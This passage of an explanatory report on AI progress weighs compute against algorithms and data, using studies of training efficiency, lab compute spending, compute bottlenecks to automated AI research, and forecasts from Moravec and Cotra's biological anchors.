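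The measured rate therefore depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs rises by 63 per cent a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so that comparison shows no progress.

The unit also matters. The next table shows the two fitted curves at three budgets, and only the smallest budget is within the range of the experiments. The published exponents are rounded, so the bottom row could be wrong by a factor of about two.

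| | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, loss above the floor | 3.36 | 2.12 | 1.33 |
| Transformer, loss above the floor | 2.80 | 1.47 | 0.78 |
| Difference in loss | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Compute the LSTM would need to catch up | 15 times | 220 times | 3,300 times |

The transformer's lead in loss is about the same at the largest budget as at the smallest. In both cases it gives the right token a typical probability about 1.75 times as high as the LSTM does. The compute-equivalent gain still grows two-hundredfold, because the LSTM's curve flattens and it needs far more compute for the same reduction in loss. The transformer can therefore be said to have helped equally at every scale if progress is measured by the quality of predictions, or mostly at large scale if it is measured by the compute needed to match them.

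Language models pose a similar problem to the chess table, where much of the improvement needed both the new program and the new machine. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic improvements since 2012 may give only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years. At a 2023 budget, they give a 3,360-fold gain. Attributing that whole gain to algorithms leaves the ten-millionfold growth in compute with 66 per cent of progress on a logarithmic scale. Attributing to algorithms only the 20-fold gain that was available without more compute raises compute's share to 88 per cent. Compute has the larger share either way, but 22 percentage points depend on how the gains that needed both are attributed.

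Even if compute was the main driver, these figures do not imply that the same progress would have happened without the new ideas. By the fitted curves, a developer who had kept the LSTM would have needed thousands of times more compute to match a 2023 transformer. That estimate understates the difficulty because it counts only FLOPs. An LSTM processes its training text one token at a time, so extra chips could not have sped up its training as much as a transformer's.

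Growing compute may also have influenced which ideas people developed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual measure of algorithmic progress to economists' measure of technical progress, which is the growth left over after accounting for known inputs. It then describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to use them, so a sudden improvement in algorithms would have little effect until compute caught up. But it adds that researchers may have produced algorithms suited to large budgets because their budgets were growing. With a fixed budget, they might have looked for ways to make small training runs more effective, as academic laboratories do to some extent now. Rebel's developers likewise tuned their program for the machine they had. Gundlach's experiments show that the ideas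 people found work best with a lot of compute, but they can't show what people would have found without it.

### Data as an algorithm

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually include every improvement except increased compute, and much of that may be better training text. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that the term "algorithmic progress" is therefore misleading. Developers have moved from lightly filtered web pages to carefully selected text and text written by other models. In his view, developers mainly increased model size and data from 2022 to 2024, and real changes in method, including reinforcement learning and new attention designs, have played a larger role since then.

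Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effects of training text and training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They trained models using combinations of the two, with compute budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to a factor of 3.7.

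Multiplying these gives 44, but when they changed both together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. In Gundlach's experiments, too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate ones. The 15-fold gain is also far below the 729-fold gain implied by the 2024 historical estimate of 3-fold a year. The experiment's small scale may explain part of the difference, since some of the newer techniques mainly keep very large training runs stable. Patel and Han think model research may have contributed mainly by making large amounts of compute usable at all, which their experiment could not measure.

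Their ratio of data to methods may not hold for larger models either. A small model learns from a limited amount of text, so removing the worst of it helps a lot. Strict filtering would leave too little text for a large model, which would have to train on the same pages many times. The result also depends on the tests. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the 2019 collection of web pages recommended by Reddit users. The tests were in ordinary English prose, so training on patents helped little. On a programming test, the order might well be different.

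*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers another check. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a small open project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The essay suggests that this fall could be the product of four factors: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from running the hardware more efficiently and 8 from better data. Only the total and the hardware price come from data. The author, who has never trained a language model, chose the other factors to fit. The breakdown still shows that a large fall in cost doesn't require a large improvement in algorithms.

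Efficient use of hardware is also hard to classify. The essay gives the example of a company that uses 60 per cent of its chips' capacity and then buys many more chips. The extra communication between chips lowers utilization to 40 per cent, and the company's engineers spend months bringing it back to 60. Treating this work as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain would count it twice, because the growth in compute already includes it.

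The claim that compute mattered more than ideas depends partly on whether better data counts as an idea or a resource. A clever rule for filtering web pages is an idea. Paying experts to write worked solutions buys human labour, which is neither compute nor a new method. Having a large model write text for a smaller one is a method that also uses compute, but the figures for the smaller model normally leave that compute out. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it learned from, with 3 per cent of the training compute. Most of that apparent thirtyfold gain comes from the compute already used to train the larger model.

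### Training after the first run

Nearly all these estimates cover only the initial training run. Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 2023 and left out reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because nobody had published how much compute they use to produce an answer. When Mertens and colleagues included them, compute remained the largest factor at the frontier but mattered less.

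This is a serious gap for recent years. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that set a new high in capability after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and capability rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI adds that models improved over the following year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by ideas that help only at large scale.

Ho and a co-author estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models improved as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have with ten times more initial training. But these models use more compute for every answer, so part of the gain comes from shifting compute from training to use. Anthropic has put progress in later training at about threefold a year, but it calls the figure informal and gives no reasoning for it. Developers publish so little about the compute they use at this stage that outsiders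 can't yet calculate a better estimate.

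## Compute inside AI laboratories and in forecasts

AI laboratories publish little about how they use compute, but some disclose their power capacity or research spending. From these figures and press reports, outsiders can estimate how much compute a laboratory has and roughly what it is for.

### Larger training runs and larger fleets

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence range of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run it knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a billion times as much as AlexNet's.

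The laboratories' total computing capacity has grown at a similar rate. OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of power for its chips at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into the equivalent of 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. The power figures come from OpenAI, but the conversion is an estimate, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million for 2025. Google DeepMind's capacity is even less certain, with a range of 1 to 2.5 million.

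These fleets can handle many training runs at once. Lee (2025) calculated that a single site could complete over 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*).

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT. Another hundredfold increase would have brought GPT-5's initial training to about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier.

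Epoch AI illustrates the reason with rough numbers. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on GPT-4.5's initial training and $2 million on later training. With the methods behind reasoning models, the same $2 million of later training could match GPT-4.5's performance after an initial run costing only $20 million. OpenAI could have applied these methods to a larger model, but it didn't have time to run the extra experiments and gather the extra problems to train on, because competitors were already ahead of it in coding.

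The total compute behind GPT-5 probably still rose. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024 and, based on press projections, $9 billion in 2025. A study that compares models by the compute used in their final training runs would attribute GPT-5's improvement to better methods and leave out the compute OpenAI used to develop them.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, because the later stages of training would soon make up more than a small part of the total. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so an independent estimate of its training compute would test this prediction.

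### Final runs, experiments and users

Final training runs take up a small part of research spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Spending on research and training compute | Estimated share for final runs |
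|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, to generating training data and to models that the companies never released. The shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to guess what the companies paid for chips and how efficiently they used them. One video model accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's training total, and that model could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The table measures spending rather than operations, and chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably make up a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending.

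A company behind the frontier might be able to copy what works and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's.

Serving users takes a growing share of AI laboratories' compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half its compute for its products in 2025 and half for research and training, which had taken the larger share in 2024. Research now also involves running finished models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for coding with its own models had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, so it could still be small.

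### Does finding new ideas need compute?

Laboratories would probably not spend so much on experiments if their researchers could find the same improvements just by thinking. But this spending reflects current prices and staff numbers, so it does not show what would happen if research labour became abundant while compute stayed fixed, which could happen if AI systems took over the research.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a week. If every useful result takes one researcher and one experiment, the two inputs are perfect *complements*. Hiring another 100 researchers adds nothing, because there are no chips for their experiments. If a researcher can instead work out by reasoning what an experiment would have shown, the inputs are perfect *substitutes*, and the new researchers raise weekly output from 200 results to 300.

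Most cases lie somewhere in between. Economists measure them by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. A common formula for the output R from labour L and compute K is

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

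The table shows what happens to R when labour grows and compute stays at 1.

| Research labour | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 2,550 |

If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of automated researchers could at most double output, whereas if σ is 2, adding researchers could increase it without limit.

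Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher. Their first model therefore gives a σ of about 2.6, which makes labour and compute substitutes.

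The second model measures compute by how many experiments it allows on models close in size to the best current ones. These experiments became more expensive because the models grew faster than the price of compute fell. If researchers could easily replace such experiments, companies should have cut back on them relative to staff. The ratio of experiments to staff hardly responded to the price, so this model gives a σ of about zero, which makes researchers and these experiments near-perfect complements.

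Data from four companies cannot settle which model is right. The answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the models they are meant to improve. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence mixed. Hoffmann and colleagues found a better balance of model size and training text for Chinchilla by extrapolating from smaller runs. But some ideas, such as the transformer, gain much of their advantage only at large scale, so small tests can understate their value. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a laboratory could learn more by giving randomly chosen teams extra staff or chips or, more cheaply, by asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

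### Automated research on fixed compute

If AI systems could do AI research, each improvement might speed up the search for the next one, even with no new chips. Whether this would continue depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, fully automated research would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half, if r stayed the same and nothing else became a bottleneck.

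Research is not yet fully automated, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how much today's models would have to raise research productivity for progress to sustain its own acceleration. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of capability on which a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. Assuming that efficiency has grown as fast as research effort (r = 1), each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent (1 divided by 0.065). Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Its engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out at about 9 per cent per point. They probably overestimated the benefit, but the latest models could also have raised productivity by more per point than this average.

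Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that acceleration requires AI to improve in both efficiency and capability. If AI becomes more efficient only at research tasks it can already do, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If it takes on more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work.

He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of these growth rates on a logarithmic scale is 1.07, barely above the required 1, and its 95 per cent range runs from 0.45 to 2.52. The range of tasks that AI can do seems to be growing fast enough, though that estimate is uncertain too. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations, but he says this figure is not a probability. His model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so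 it ignores the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

Another possible limit is that better algorithms need more training compute to be useful. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. Researchers usually assume that capability is A × T, so more of one can make up for less of the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this with an extreme alternative in which capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T.

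| | A = 100, T = 100 | A = 1,000, T = 100 | A = 1,000, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability = A × T | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Capability = min(A, T) × T | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the second row, a tenfold improvement in algorithms achieves nothing until compute grows to match, so automated research on fixed compute would stall. The paper suggests that automated researchers might avoid this by looking for algorithms that make better use of small runs, but nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

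METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has some direct evidence on what AI agents can find when they do research. It had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. According to the same paper, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run. The returns to human work fell much more slowly. This was a single task, and the results may not apply to newer agents.

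### Moravec's dates

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec put the computing power of the human brain at about 10¹³ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach this by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. Ten years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he raised the figure to 10¹⁴ by the following steps:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
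2. A computer program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴.
4. At the rate at which computers were improving, cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s.

The hardware was ready by the dates he forecast. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10¹³ operations per second in 2002, eight years before the first of those dates. By 2022, a home-computer graphics card costing less than $2,000 could perform more than 10¹⁴ operations per second using low-precision arithmetic.

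No program of 2002 or 2010 came close to general human intelligence, although supercomputers had reached Moravec's first figure. Today's language models do many kinds of intellectual work on hardware of roughly the size he described. His calculation covers only running a mind, however, and training these models takes far more compute. A machine that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 160,000 years to repeat Grok 4's training.

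### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, estimates when someone could afford the compute to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra started from several biological quantities, or "anchors", that might indicate how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods.

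| Anchor | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| A human brain's activity from birth to about age 32 | 10²⁴ |
| Training a neural network of about the brain's size, for tasks with quick or slow feedback | 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ |
| Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ |
| The activity of all animal brains over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ |

The first figure, for example, is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and estimated when training would become affordable. She assumed that the compute needed would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved, and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it approached 1 per cent of US output. Her median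 date was about 2050.

Training Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as the lifetime anchor, but the model did not transform the economy. This counts only slightly against her forecast, because she gave that anchor a 5 per cent weight and expected training to be less efficient than human learning. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million, which is fairly close to her guess about spending.

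Cotra's assumed growth rates now look too slow. They imply that *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, would grow about 2.5-fold a year after 2025. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate about tenfold growth a year, combining 1.5-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from algorithms. A billionfold increase would take 9 years at their rate and about 23 at hers. The two estimates differ most on algorithms, where the evidence is weakest. In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040.

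In 2021 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach, arguing that brains and computers use operations so differently that the number one needs is a poor guide to the number the other needs. He also argued that nobody can date the discovery of an algorithm by counting operations, and cited Moravec's date of 2010 as a forecast that failed this way. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that he used the anchors mainly to set rough bounds on when transformative AI might arrive. That is a reasonable use, but the anchors range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹, so the bounds are very wide and the date depends heavily on the weights Cotra chose.

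### If the growth of compute slows

The growth of training compute could slow for several reasons. Part of that growth has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI expects these to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which extending them would no longer be worthwhile. Money and electricity may also run short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a report that local opposition got at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

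In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker examined how slower growth in compute would affect METR's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person takes on tasks that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve as laboratories use more compute for research. Since compute and the horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they concluded that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute.

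Suppose the horizon doubles every 7 months and the growth rate of compute then halves. The researchers estimate that algorithms supply 46 per cent of the horizon's growth. If algorithms keep improving at their old rate, the doubling time rises to only 9.6 months. If algorithmic progress slows along with compute, as in the researchers' model, it rises to 14 months. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, they found that models able to do month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability could arrive seven years later than the past trend suggests. The model excludes the possibility that automated research accelerates while compute stays fixed, so anyone who expects that will reject the forecast.

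Growth in total compute has not slowed yet, so nobody can test the forecast directly. However, the best models' final training runs did grow slowly for a while. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The time horizon still grew faster than before. In the METR figures that Tadepalli cites, it doubled every 131 days from 2023, compared with every 196 days over the whole period from 2019 to 2025. This counts against forecasts based only on the size of the final run, but it is compatible with Whitfill's model, because laboratories' total compute, including compute for experiments, kept growing quickly.

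### Are the returns to scale fading?

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Hooker questions whether anyone can forecast a model's abilities from compute. She argues that the relationship between the two is unstable and that adding training compute alone brings diminishing gains. Scaling laws predict a model's loss better than its abilities, and small recent models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier. For example, Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters.

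Parameter counts exaggerate this difference. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so by the usual formula the smaller model took about a fifth of the compute. That is still a large saving, and it shows that methods and data improved. More compute still helped, since the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did better than the 8B model after training on the same amount of text. Small models are also often trained on text generated by larger ones, so some of their success depends on compute that their own figures leave out.

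Investment in compute is weaker evidence against Hooker than it seems. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. But about half of its 2025 compute went to serving users, and much of the rest probably went to experiments. A company could have good reason to buy far more chips even if it expected little from a larger training run.
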